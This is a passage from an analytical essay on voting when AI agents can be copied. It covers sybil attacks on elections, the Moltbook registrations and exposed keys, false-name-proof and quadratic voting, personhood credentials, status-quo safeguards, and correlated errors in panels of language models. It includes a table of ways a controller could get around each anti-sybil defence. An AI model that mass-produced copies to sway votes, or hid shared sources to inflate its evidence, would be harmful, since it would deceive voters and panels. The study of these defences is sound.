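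The newcomer in this experiment was a separate person. If it were a copy belonging to one of the two-vote members, that clan would have 3 votes, any two of the three parties could win, and each would expect 40 points. If it belonged to the strongest member, that clan's 4 votes would give it a veto and, in theory, nearly all the points. In the first row, a member with a veto earned only 70 points, rising to 79 in the last four periods, because its partners held out for far more than the single point the model predicts for them. This suggests that people would not let the clan collect as much as the theory predicts.

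The enlarged game is also an exception to the finding that extra turns to propose are worthless. The newcomer is of so little use as a partner that, in the equilibrium, it earns money only from its own proposals. If it proposed twice as often as each of the others, its expected share would rise from 1/8 to 2/11. A weak player may therefore profit from copies that add no votes but give it more chances to be drawn as proposer.

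Montero, Sefton and Zhang (2005), in *Enlargement and the Balance of Power*, also studied groups that gained a member. Drouvelis and colleagues report that when any player could make or amend a proposal at any time, earnings came quite close to the Shapley values, and the strongest member did better than under the random draw.

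## An election in which voters can be manufactured

Two copies were enough to give one member of a group of four a veto. In an open election, a controller may be able to add thousands. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. Human reproduction doesn't force this choice so quickly, because children can't vote for many years and may not vote as their parents would like.

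Suppose an assembly has 100 agents, each with a different controller and one vote. Sixty oppose a proposal and 40 support it. One supporter starts 30 copies of itself and registers them as members. The proposal now passes by 70 votes to 60, although none of the original 100 agents has changed its vote.

### 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

People can already register AI agents in bulk on platforms where agents vote, though so far little depends on the result. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, lets them post, comment and vote on each other's posts, and it records their reputation as "karma". *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the site's database was open to anyone. At the end of January 2026, the database listed 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents per owner. Moltbook set no limit on how fast anyone could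 register agents, so a simple loop could have added millions. It also had no way to check whether an "agent" was a program or a person.

These figures count accounts, many of which may have had no running agent behind them. An average of 88 could also mean that most owners had one agent and a few had thousands. Even so, if Moltbook had decided anything by a vote of all accounts, one person could have registered another 1.6 million and outvoted everyone else. The open database also contained every agent's access key, so a stranger could have acted, and presumably voted, through existing accounts without creating any.

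### When extra votes are free

Conitzer (2007) proved in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* that a voting rule can achieve little when voters can freely create extra identities. He considered rules that treat all votes alike and all options alike, and under which nobody does better by abstaining or by voting under several names. With two options, the best such rule selects an option if it receives every vote and otherwise tosses a fair coin.

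To prove this for two options, suppose A and B each have at least one vote. If a second vote for A raised A's chances, a lone supporter of A would cast it under another name. If it lowered them, a real second supporter would do better not to vote. The second vote therefore changes nothing, and neither does any later one. The same is true of votes for B, so every divided electorate must get the same result as one split 1 to 1. If the rule treats both options alike, that result must be a coin toss.

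Under this rule, the 30 copies in the assembly would be useless, but so would the majority of 60, because even a 100 to 1 vote leads to a coin toss.

With more than two options, the rule draws two at random, selects one if every voter prefers it to the other, and tosses a coin if the voters disagree. Suppose the options are A, B and C, and every voter ranks A first but they disagree about B and C. A wins if it is drawn, which happens two times in three. Otherwise, a coin toss decides between B and C.

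A rule that favours one option doesn't need the coin. For example, a proposal might pass only if every vote supports it. Copies then don't help a supporter, and an opponent needs only one vote to block the proposal. But this rule gives every member a veto, so an assembly of 100 could hardly change anything.

### When extra votes cost something

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assumed that each voter's first vote is free and every further vote costs c. They measure c against the value of winning, so c = 0.01 means that an extra vote costs 1% of what victory is worth to the voter. If A has a votes, B has b votes, and a is at least as large as b, their rule selects A with probability

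min{1, 1/2 + c(a − b)}.

The formula applies when both options receive votes. An option that receives every vote always wins. Each extra vote costs c and raises the chance of winning by at most c, so a voter never gains by buying one. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other rule meeting their conditions follows the majority more closely.

When c = 0.01 and opponents of the proposal lead by 20 votes in the assembly, it passes with probability 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If one supporter adds 30 copies, its side leads by 10 and the probability rises to 0.6. The supporter gains 0.3 and pays 30 × 0.01 = 0.3, so it breaks even.

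An option is certain to win once it leads by 1/(2c) votes, which is 50 in this example. That threshold stays the same as the electorate grows, while the typical lead gets larger. An option with 60% support leads by 50 once there are 250 voters. Wagman and Conitzer prove that if voters form their preferences independently, the probability that the rule selects the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. This holds even if each voter is equally likely to prefer either option, because near ties become rare.

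The guarantee requires the organiser to know a value of c that is not too high for any voter, which is difficult when a voter has a lot at stake. If a copy costs $1, c is 0.01 for a controller to whom victory is worth $100, but 0.00001 for one to whom it is worth $100,000. The organiser has to use the lower figure for everyone. The 60 opponents would then win with a probability of only 50.02%, and an option with 60% support would need about 250,000 voters to be sure of winning.

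Creating another identity may also take less effort in future. Wagman and Conitzer's example was opening another email account, which usually meant solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to stop computer programs. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, consider CAPTCHAs inadequate against sophisticated AI.

### When supporters share the cost

The 30 copies were unprofitable because one supporter paid their entire cost of 0.3. If all 40 supporters split that cost, each pays 0.0075 and still gains 0.3.

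To prevent this, a rule has to make an extra vote less effective when more people could share its cost. If A has k supporters, each would pay c/k for another vote, so that vote may raise A's chances by only c/k. Wagman and Conitzer's best rule for this case replaces c(a − b) in the formula with

c · [1/b + 1/(b + 1) + … + 1/(a − 1)].

In the assembly, with c = 0.01, the sum in brackets is about 0.41, so the 60 opponents win with a probability of about 50.4%.

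Adding voters doesn't solve the problem, because the sum depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two sides. With c = 0.1, a majority of two to one wins about 57% of the time, whether the electorate has 300 members or 3 million. Wagman and Conitzer prove that when each voter prefers A with a probability between 1/3 and 2/3, the rule contradicts the majority at least 40% of the time in very large electorates. If c is 0.01, that minimum rises to 49%.

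This stronger rule is necessary only if supporters can hold each other to a deal. Strangers often can't, so an organiser might risk using the simpler one. The risk is greater with AI agents if they become good at making binding agreements. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to make such agreements easier to enforce, and suggest that institutions that depend on coordination being weak, such as campaign finance laws, may need revision. The main difficulty here is that the other 39 supporters can contribute, which defeats the simpler rule. Copies that draw on one controller's budget matter less, since that controller pays the whole cost and wins only once.

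### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl popularised, also puts a price on extra votes. A voter may buy several votes on one question, paying v² for v votes, so the first vote costs 1, the second 3 and the tenth 19. People who care more buy more votes, but because each vote costs more than the last, they soon reach a point where another isn't worth the price.

Charging the square of the number of votes bought works only if the organiser can tell when the same person is buying all of them. Ten votes cost 10² = 100 from one identity, but only 10 × 1² = 10 from ten identities. With a budget of 100, the buyer could get 10 votes under one identity or 100 votes under a hundred identities.

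In a weighted council, dividing a fixed number of votes among several names left the total unchanged. Under quadratic voting, dividing credits among several accounts increases the total number of votes. Suppose each voter receives 100 free credits, and fractions of a vote are allowed. One account can turn its credits into 10 votes, the square root of its credits. If its owner spreads the same 100 credits over ten accounts, each gets √10 votes, or about 3.16, for a total of 31.6. If each new account comes with its own 100 credits, the ten accounts have 100 votes.

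A fee for each account raises the price but doesn't restore the quadratic rule. Let f be the fee for every account, including the first. Buying v votes through m accounts then costs

v²/m + fm.

A buyer who wants v votes and pays a fee of f per account spends the least by using v/√f accounts, for a total of 2v√f. With a fee of 4, ten votes cost 40 through five accounts, and twenty votes cost 80 through ten. Each vote costs 4 no matter how many the buyer already has, although the system was supposed to make each additional vote more expensive.

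### Other ways to count the assembly

An organiser who wants to keep ordinary majority voting can try to find the extra voters or reduce their weight. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) note in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that online organisations often avoid burdensome checks because they want as many users as possible. They think combining methods is the most promising approach.

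The table applies six methods to the assembly after one supporter has added 30 copies. It assumes each method works as intended, and the last column gives one way to get around each method.

| Rule | Votes for and against | What the supporter could use instead |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per instance | 70–60 | nothing more needed |
| One credential per person | 40–60 | 21 credentials from people who weren't voting |
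| One vote per controller | 40–60 | 21 false owners |
| Votes divided among copies | 40–60 | 21 new agents that don't count as copies |
| Newcomers get a tenth of a vote | 43–60 | 201 copies, or 21 that wait for a full vote |
| Similar voters share one vote | 40–60 | 21 copies that look unrelated |
| 30 added votes for the status quo | 70–90 | 51 copies, if the organiser expects only 30 |

### One person or one controller, one vote

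Adler and colleagues propose *personhood credentials*, digital proofs that the holder is human. An issuer, such as a government, gives each eligible person at most one. The holder can prove to a website that they have a credential without revealing which one. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same on that site, so it can refuse a second account. Neither the issuer nor other websites can trace what the person does there.

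The scheme relies on AI systems being unable to pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography. An issuer could therefore require people to appear in person or show a physical document. Some systems use biometrics instead, and *Personhood Credentials* (2025) describes one that recognises people by their iris patterns. Adler and colleagues don't think biometrics are essential. A state could simply issue a credential to everyone with a tax number.

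A credential shows that a person exists, but it can't show who decided how to vote. People might sell or lend theirs, or let an AI assistant vote for them. In the assembly, 21 credentials from people who weren't voting would be enough to pass the proposal, as would 11 from people who opposed it. The privacy protections also make some duplicates harder to find. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, each limiting people to one credential. A forum that accepted credentials from five issuers might therefore give one person five accounts and be unable to link them.

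AI agents can't obtain these credentials, so an assembly of agents would have to give votes to the people behind them. A rule of one vote per controller would do this, and would also give votes to firms and other organisations. On Moltbook it would have reduced 1.5 million voters to about 17,000. But owner accounts on a website are also easy to create, and a firm can register subsidiaries to gain more votes.

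Identifying who controls an agent is hardest where agents from many organisations meet on the open internet. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, notes that such environments have no central governing authority and lists standards for agent identity among the remaining gaps.

Another possibility is to give one vote to each lineage, meaning an original and everything copied from it. The result depends on what counts as the original. If it is the trained model, thousands of unrelated customers who use that model have to share a vote. If it is a running agent, a controller can get 21 votes by starting 21 agents from the same model with the same instructions, since none of them is a copy of an existing agent.

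The organiser may not have to check everyone. Conitzer, in *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness*, suggests looking at the votes first, then checking only certain groups of them for a common author and discarding any extra votes from the same author. Suppose A leads B by 60 votes to 40. If the organiser establishes that 41 of A's votes came from different voters, A must have the majority, since B has at most 40 real supporters. This saves 59 checks, but each of the remaining 41 is as difficult as before.

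### Votes that are divided, earned or discounted

In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among "ems", the economist Robin Hanson's term for human minds that run as software, one contributor proposes dividing the vote. A mind that makes a copy shares its voting power with the copy, so the total never changes. The 31 instances in the assembly would each have 1/31 of a vote.

After ten rounds in which every instance copies itself once, each instance's share is 1/1,024 of a vote, however different the instances have become. But a new agent that doesn't count as a copy may receive a whole vote. An assembly could prevent this by making everyone who starts an agent share a vote with it, but it would then have to find out who started each agent.

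Another contributor would give copies full votes after a waiting period, so that they have time to develop their own views. That would at least prevent a mind from gaining votes by copying itself just before an election and merging the copies afterwards. Others replied that designers could make copies that never diverge, and that competition would favour such copies because they remain loyal.

A third proposal there would punish illegal copying by transferring the maker's property and legal rights to the copy. This would alarm an agent that cares about its own position, but an agent with a non-indexical goal would lose nothing it cares about, because the copy would use the vote exactly as the original would have.

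Reputation systems also make newcomers wait for influence, but require them to earn it. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes one for AI agents that vote on what to include in a shared knowledge base. An agent's local score is α/(α + β), where α and β start at 1. Good outcomes increase α and bad ones increase β, so an agent with eight good outcomes and no bad ones rises from 1/2 to 9/10. An agent's voting weight depends on this score and on how much other trusted agents trust it, and stays between a fixed minimum and maximum. Newcomers have the minimum weight, whatever their score.

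Johnson compared the system with majority voting in a simulation of 100 agents. Under moderate adversity, 82.6% of the items it accepted were good, against 79.1% for majority voting. Under heavier stress, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Reputation weighting accounted for some of the improvement, but keeping votes secret until everyone had voted contributed the most. Such votes concern facts, so it also matters whether agreement among many copies is evidence of truth. Johnson left a full analysis of deliberate attacks to later work, so we can't judge from the simulation how well the system would resist an attacker who patiently creates voters.

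An agent gains reputation when its vote agrees with the final decision, so copies can build reputation by following the majority on questions their controller doesn't care about. Once there are enough copies to decide the outcome, their votes make them look reliable and their opponents unreliable. A controller could save time by trying to steal an established account. The keys exposed on Moltbook included those of its best-known agents, one of which had more than 500,000 karma.

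An organiser could give less weight to voters who resemble each other, without waiting for any of them to prove themselves. If the 31 instances are practically identical, they can share one vote. Their controller's obvious response is to vary irrelevant traits, such as writing style or favourite colour, while keeping their opinion on the proposal the same. If the organiser then compares opinions, honest people who agree with each other lose voting weight too. At the extreme, a thousand independent supporters of a proposal would share a single vote.

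*Ideas wanted* suggests replacing elected leaders with a composite mind made from memories that every citizen contributes. Merging duplicate memories would mean that recent copies add almost nothing. This avoids judging citizens by their opinions, but a controller could still gain influence by giving its copies different experiences.

### Favouring the status quo

Computer scientists call fake and duplicate voters *sybils*. Some rules designed to resist them don't try to identify individual sybils. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) describes work by Shahaf and colleagues that uses the status quo as a safeguard. They want *safety*, meaning that sybils can't change the status quo against the will of genuine voters, and *liveness*, meaning that genuine voters can still change it when sybils object.

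One method is to add imaginary votes for the status quo. If the assembly believes that 30 of its 130 votes are fake, it adds 30 votes against the proposal. When the sybils support the proposal, their votes and the imaginary ones cancel out, so it passes only if most of the 100 genuine voters support it. When the sybils oppose it, there are 60 extra votes against it, so it needs the support of at least 81 of the 100 genuine voters.

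With 50 sybils, the supporters would face 100 extra votes, so a proposal would fail even if every genuine voter backed it. Fifty is a third of the 150 votes cast, which matches Shahaf and colleagues' result that liveness is possible only while sybils make up less than a third. This limit would rule the method out for a site like Moltbook, where nearly 99% of accounts would have been sybils if only one account per owner had counted as genuine.

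Low turnout makes the problem worse. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, 2020) studies elections with both sybils and abstentions. Suppose only 60 of the assembly's genuine members vote, but all 30 sybils do. The sybils now cast a third of the votes, and the 60 can't change anything even if they all agree, because the sybils and the 30 imaginary votes can match them. The organiser could add only 10 imaginary votes, but then 21 genuine supporters and the 30 sybils could defeat the other 39 genuine voters and the 10 imaginary votes by 51 to 49. Meir shows that adding votes for the status quo gives the best possible balance between these two dangers, though it can't remove either.

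The method also needs an estimate of how many sybils there are. *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections* treats this as a statistical problem. Each voter has a random number of identities, which the organiser can influence with measures such as CAPTCHAs, and the organiser then tests how likely the announced winner is to be the right one. One controller with a million accounts could easily make such an estimate wrong. A controller who prefers the status quo doesn't even have to hide its copies, because the more fakes the organiser suspects, the harder the status quo is to change.

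### Regulating production

Bostrom and Shulman's other option is to keep the voting rule and limit how many voters anyone may create. If each member of the assembly could legally make only one copy, a single supporter couldn't overturn the result. At least 21 of the 40 supporters would have to make a copy, and the opponents could respond with copies of their own.

A tax or licence fee could achieve something similar. In Wagman and Conitzer's model, ordinary majority voting is already safe from a single voter if each extra vote costs at least half of what victory is worth. The fee would have to be very high to deter a controller with a lot to gain, and copying could still be worthwhile if supporters shared the fee.

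Any such limit has to apply to privately owned computers. Bostrom and Shulman accept this, and argue more generally that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of running digital minds. To protect privacy, they suggest that an AI inspector could examine a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and erase its memory of everything else. A contributor to *Ideas wanted* was less optimistic, comparing the task to enforcing copyright, and thought that licensing copies would end free software and put all hardware under government control.

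Regulating the production of every agent would restrict much ordinary activity. Companies start hundreds of agents to write software, and none of those agents needs a vote. A narrower law could leave copying unrestricted and regulate only voter registration, but the organiser would then have to solve the identity problem again.

### Copies with a claim to vote

So far this section has treated copies only as a threat to other voters. But if some future AI systems are conscious or have interests that matter morally, excluding them needs a justification. Bostrom and Shulman themselves propose that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same abilities and conscious experience and differ only in how they came into existence. An exact copy meets that condition, so counting it as 1/31 of a voter because it was made by copying looks like discrimination by birth.

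Personhood credentials wouldn't help such a copy, because Adler and colleagues use "person" to mean a human being. They take no position on whether future AI systems should count as persons in a moral or legal sense. If a society decided that some of them should, it would need another way to register those voters.

*Ideas wanted* contains two practical objections to excluding copies. If copying is useful, people will do it whatever the voting rule, and the result may be either a large majority without votes or an illegal population that the government has to suppress. Dividing rights among copies can also be harsh when the rights include more than a vote, because a hundredth of a guaranteed minimum income may be too little to live on.

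Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal moral status doesn't always require equal treatment, because the law may have overriding practical reasons to distinguish between two beings. Their example is a set of copies produced by illegal mass replication. The law might limit the copies' political power to remove the incentive for making them and to reduce the damage.

This is a reasonable way to deal with the manufacturer, because it removes the main electoral reason for making copies. It is harder on the copies, who lose their votes because of someone else's crime. It also covers only illegal copying. Lawful copies would keep their claim to equal treatment, so the law would have to limit production enough for the electorate to absorb them.

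Elsewhere, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related instances might share some rights collectively, such as intellectual property. A shared vote would suit a clan whose members always agree. But if 16 of 31 copies later supported a proposal and 15 opposed it, the clan's single vote would not reflect the views of the 15. Dividing the vote among the copies would let each express its view, so it is fairer to copies that change their minds, and it gives their maker no more votes than before.

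Giving every copy a full vote might not protect the copies that most need protection. Bostrom and Shulman worry that an unusually compliant mind could copy itself until its copies formed an enormous, exploited underclass, because employers would want such workers. If those workers were also designed to support their maker's cause, they might vote to keep their own conditions unchanged.

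## A panel of copies voting on a question of fact

When a panel votes on a question of fact, such as whether a bridge is safe, each vote matters only as evidence about the right answer, whereas an election counts each vote because the voter's preferences matter, however well informed the voter is. A majority on a panel of copies of one agent can be much weaker evidence than a majority of unrelated voters, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. This is true even if every copy is honest and nobody has added copies to sway the result.

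### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each of n voters picks the right one with probability p, and their errors are independent. If n is odd, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. If p is above 1/2, this probability approaches 1 as the group grows. Eleven voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority about 75% of the time, and 101 such voters do so about 98% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, call results of this kind the technical core of epistemic arguments for democracy, which defend it as a way of reaching correct decisions.

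If each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group does worse. When each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 voters and about 2% with 101.

In one sense, copies of a language model meet the independence condition of Condorcet's jury theorem. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers a fixed model that answers the same prompt repeatedly under the same settings. Its answers differ only by chance, so they are independent for that question. But p, the theorem's probability that a voter is correct, is then the model's chance of getting that particular question right, which may be far from its average over many questions.

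Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 30% of the time on the other half. A single copy averages 60%, but a panel of 101 copies deciding by majority vote averages about 50%, because it gets nearly all the easy questions right and nearly all the hard ones wrong.

A panel can't tell from its votes which kind of question it faces, because a model that is right 70% of the time splits its votes the same way as one that is right 30% of the time. Some disagreement is normal even in an excellent panel. With 20 independent voters who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two voters dissent about 61% of the time. If a large panel hardly ever splits, the questions may be easy, or its members may be making the same errors.

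### How much correlated votes are worth

Let r be the correlation between two voters' errors over a set of questions. If n voters each estimate a quantity, and each voter's error has variance s², the variance of their average is

s² · [1 + (n − 1)r] / n.

With independent errors it would be s²/n. For estimating an average, n correlated votes therefore carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

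independent ones. At r = 0.5, 100 votes are worth 100/50.5, or about two. However many voters join, their votes are never worth more than 1/r independent ones.

The formula assumes that the voters' errors have equal variances, as *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes. It also applies to averages, whereas a majority vote depends on whether more than half of the voters are right on each question. Two panels can have the same accuracy and the same r but very different majorities:

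- In a steady panel, each voter is right 85% of the time on half of the questions and 55% of the time on the other half.
- In an uneven panel, each voter is right 77.5% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the remaining fifth.

In both panels, a voter is right 70% of the time on average and r is about 0.11, so even a very large panel is equivalent to only about nine independent voters. A majority of nine such independent voters would be right 90% of the time. But a very large steady panel gets practically every question right, while a very large uneven one gets only 80% right because it fails on every question where its members are usually wrong. Aksu (2026) gives the general condition in *Odds Law*: even a very large panel keeps some chance of being wrong exactly when shared causes of error can push its members' accuracy below 1/2.

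Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, calculate the remaining error for a model in which each voter's judgement mixes a shared factor with an individual one. If ρ is the correlation between these underlying judgements (which differs from the correlation between the votes), an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

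Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the majority is wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for a single voter.

### How often one model repeats its mistakes

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured r, the correlation between errors in repeated answers from the same model. They gave 15 models 529 questions that called for a rough numerical estimate and collected 2.51 million answers from teams of 2 to 30 instances. With errors measured in powers of ten, r was 0.906, so 30 answers from the same model were equivalent to 1.10 independent ones.

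Averaging 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. It would have reduced the error by at least 74% if the answers had scattered evenly around the true value. The answers to any single question did vary independently, as the argument about repeated sampling implies, but they were centered on the wrong number.

A majority vote among copies of one model gains little over a single vote. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that approved or rejected items in four tasks, including code review and claim checking. When they sampled one model several times, the correlation between the underlying judgements had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three samples was hardly better than a single sample.

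*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) studied models that plan multi-step tasks. When a wrong plan won the majority in one run of a small Qwen model, the same plan won again in 24 of 25 cases. Changing how plans were generated made little difference for that model but helped GPT-4o-mini, where the wrong winner under one method also won under the other in only 5 of 22 cases. Copies that work in different ways may therefore share fewer errors than copies that all work the same way.

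### Different models share mistakes too

A panel can also use different models, but this helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice answers. In the first, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In the second, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

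Models from the same company were more alike, and so were more accurate models, even from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, which makes them nearly copies for the purposes of a panel. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap. Even when all nine models agreed, they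 were right only 90.9% of the time.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the panel's best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. But one can't always know in advance which model is best, and a panel sometimes beats all its members even when their votes are correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes such a panel for checking product data, whose 21 combinations of models and prompts were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

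The table adds two more panels: three models from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) that forecast the answers to 568 questions, and ten models from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) that judged other models' answers. The last column uses the formula for averages, so its figures are not predictions of how often a majority will be right.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Votes | Worth in independent votes |
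|---|---|---|---|
| One model answering repeatedly (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.91 | 30 | 1.1 |
| Answers from different models (Fortuna and Bertalanič) | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting models (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| Combinations of models and prompts (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Models judging answers (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |

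The correlations depend on the questions as well as the models. A mistake in the answer key, for instance, marks every good model wrong at once. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of their questions as possible mistakes of this kind, but removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%. Kohli's test counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people, who often disagreed among themselves. Most of the models in these studies are also small or no longer among the strongest. I still don't expect better models to solve the problem, because accurate models shared more of their mistakes.

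### Epistemic sybils

Researchers can measure these correlations because they already know the answers. A panel facing a new question has only its members' reports. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, asks when another report adds evidence. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports received so far, and Z a new report. Z is an *epistemic sybil* if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

Here I stands for mutual information, the amount by which Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. A way of combining reports is *epistemic-sybil-resistant* if adding such a report never changes its conclusion. The definition doesn't depend on intent or wording, so a copy that honestly summarises an earlier report in new words is an epistemic sybil, while a copy that reads a second document usually isn't.

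Bara proves that the reports alone can't show which of these has happened. Suppose a yes-or-no question is equally likely to have either answer, and two reports, each right 70% of the time, both say yes. If one merely repeats the other, the probability that yes is correct remains 70%. If they are independent, it is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 84.5%.

In both cases, the panel receives two "yes" reports. A rule based only on those reports must give the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

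It doesn't follow that a panel should always count reports from the same source as one. Suppose a document differs from the truth by an error with variance σ², and each agent adds an independent reading error with variance ν². The average of m reports then has an error variance of

σ² + ν²/m.

Adding copies reduces the reading error but not the error in the document. The formula for effective votes is exact in this model, with r = σ²/(σ² + ν²). If the copies misread the document in the same way, part of the reading error also remains, no matter how many copies vote.

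### Tracking where the evidence came from

Bara's remedy is to record the sources behind each report. A simple record lists the original documents or measurements, and a fuller one also shows which other reports an agent read before writing its own. Neither record shows how strongly reports with a common source depend on each other, so the panel has to estimate that.

He tested the idea with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read memos about the revenue of fictional companies, so it couldn't know the answers from training. Each memo's figures differed from the company's true revenue by a random error. One rule for combining the reports treated them all as independent, while another accounted for which reports came from the same memo. Both rules gave a range that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

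With one report per company, the rule that assumed independence was right 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, it was right only 26% of the time, while the accuracy of the rule that tracked memos never fell below 85%. When each of 16 reports came from a different memo, both rules were right 93% of the time, because the reports rested on separate evidence.

The tracking rule still fell short of 95%, mainly because the copies misread memos in similar ways. Bara estimated the correlation between reading errors at 0.72. By his formula, 32 readings of one memo were worth about 1.2 independent reports, compared with 2.9 if the copies had misread it independently. A rule that allowed for the correlation was right 94% to 95% of the time, though he decided to test it only after seeing the simpler rule fail.

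A record of sources can also be incomplete or false. Two data sets may share a flaw that nobody has noticed, and an agent has a reason to hide a common source if its reports count for more when they look independent. The copies' training is also a shared source. Eleven copies answering from memory all rely on it, and even copies that read separate documents may share a misconception from it.

### Weighting reports by distance

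Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, take a different approach, designed for news feeds that a campaign could flood with versions of one message. Their *clone-robust weighting* uses no record of sources, only a measure of the distance between messages. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Choose a distance threshold and link all messages that are no further apart than this.
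2. Put linked messages in the same class if they are also linked to exactly the same other messages.
3. Give every class the same total weight, and divide it equally among the messages in the class.
4. Repeat this for every threshold up to a maximum, and average the weights.

Suppose nine reports are all 0.1 apart from each other, a tenth is far from all of them, and the maximum threshold is 0.5. Below a threshold of 0.1, nothing is linked, so the nine reports have 90% of the weight. Above it, they form one class and have 50%. Their average weight over all thresholds is 58%. If there were 99 such reports, they would get 59.8%, and they could never get more than 60%, however many there were.

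Berriaud and colleagues want to limit how much attention a message gains through repetition, which is not quite the same as judging how much evidence supports it. A panel that used their method to weigh evidence could make mistakes that a record of sources would avoid. Suppose two agents test separate water samples from a river and both report "lead above the legal limit". Two tests are better evidence than one, but because the reports are identical, the method gives them no more weight together than a single report.

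Distance weighting can detect duplicated evidence that a record of sources misses. Suppose two news sites publish the same press release as their own work, and a different agent reads each one. The record lists two sources, so the panel counts the claim twice. But the articles have nearly identical wording, so if the agents quote them, distance weighting counts the claim roughly once.

Copies can also make one observation look like several by describing it in different words. Bara showed this using a simpler method that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations. He varied whether four reports came from one memo or four, and whether their explanations used similar or different wording. Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.4, while changing the number of memos altered it by 0.04, which could have been chance. The outcome was almost guaranteed, because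 a program had filled in the explanations from fixed templates without using the reports. How often wording distorts such a method's groupings in ordinary use is unknown.

### Seven votes and one observation

Suppose a panel of 13 decides questions of fact by majority. Six members are independent agents, each right 60% of the time. The other seven are copies that rely on the same document and always give the same answer, which is also right 60% of the time. The copies always form a majority, so the other six are dummies, meaning their votes never change the result. The panel is therefore right 60% of the time, the same as any single member.

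If the panel counted the seven copies as one voter, its majority would be right 71% of the time. A panel of thirteen independent members would be right 77% of the time. The copies' majority is most likely to be wrong when all six independent agents disagree with them. The copies still win by 7 votes to 6, but they are right only about 12% of the time in such cases, assuming both answers were equally likely at the start.

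A panel could limit this by voting in two stages. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of closely related models casts one vote per member but may supply only about as much information as one independent vote. It proposes that each family first settle on one answer and that the families then decide by majority. This helps when families differ in size and each is right more than half the time.

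On a question of fact, agents that run on one model supply much the same evidence, so a panel can give each of them less weight without depriving the people they represent of anything those people have a claim to. Doing this in an election would be unfair, because those people still have separate interests. A council that decides both whether a bridge is safe and who should pay for repairs may therefore need different voting weights for the two questions. Copies can deserve more than one vote between them if they have gathered separate evidence, for instance by inspecting different parts of the bridge.

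Riker's size principle doesn't apply here, because there is no prize to divide. When everyone wants the right answer, adding a member with separate evidence makes the decision more reliable and takes nothing from the others. In that case the seven copies would do better to share one vote, which would raise the panel's accuracy from 60% to 71%.

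## Two AI systems that merge into one

The seven copies on the panel could share a vote because they all wanted the right answer. Two agents with different goals would first have to settle what a single agent acting for both should do when the goals conflict. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list, proposed that they build a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and then hand over all their information and assets to it. (A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers.)

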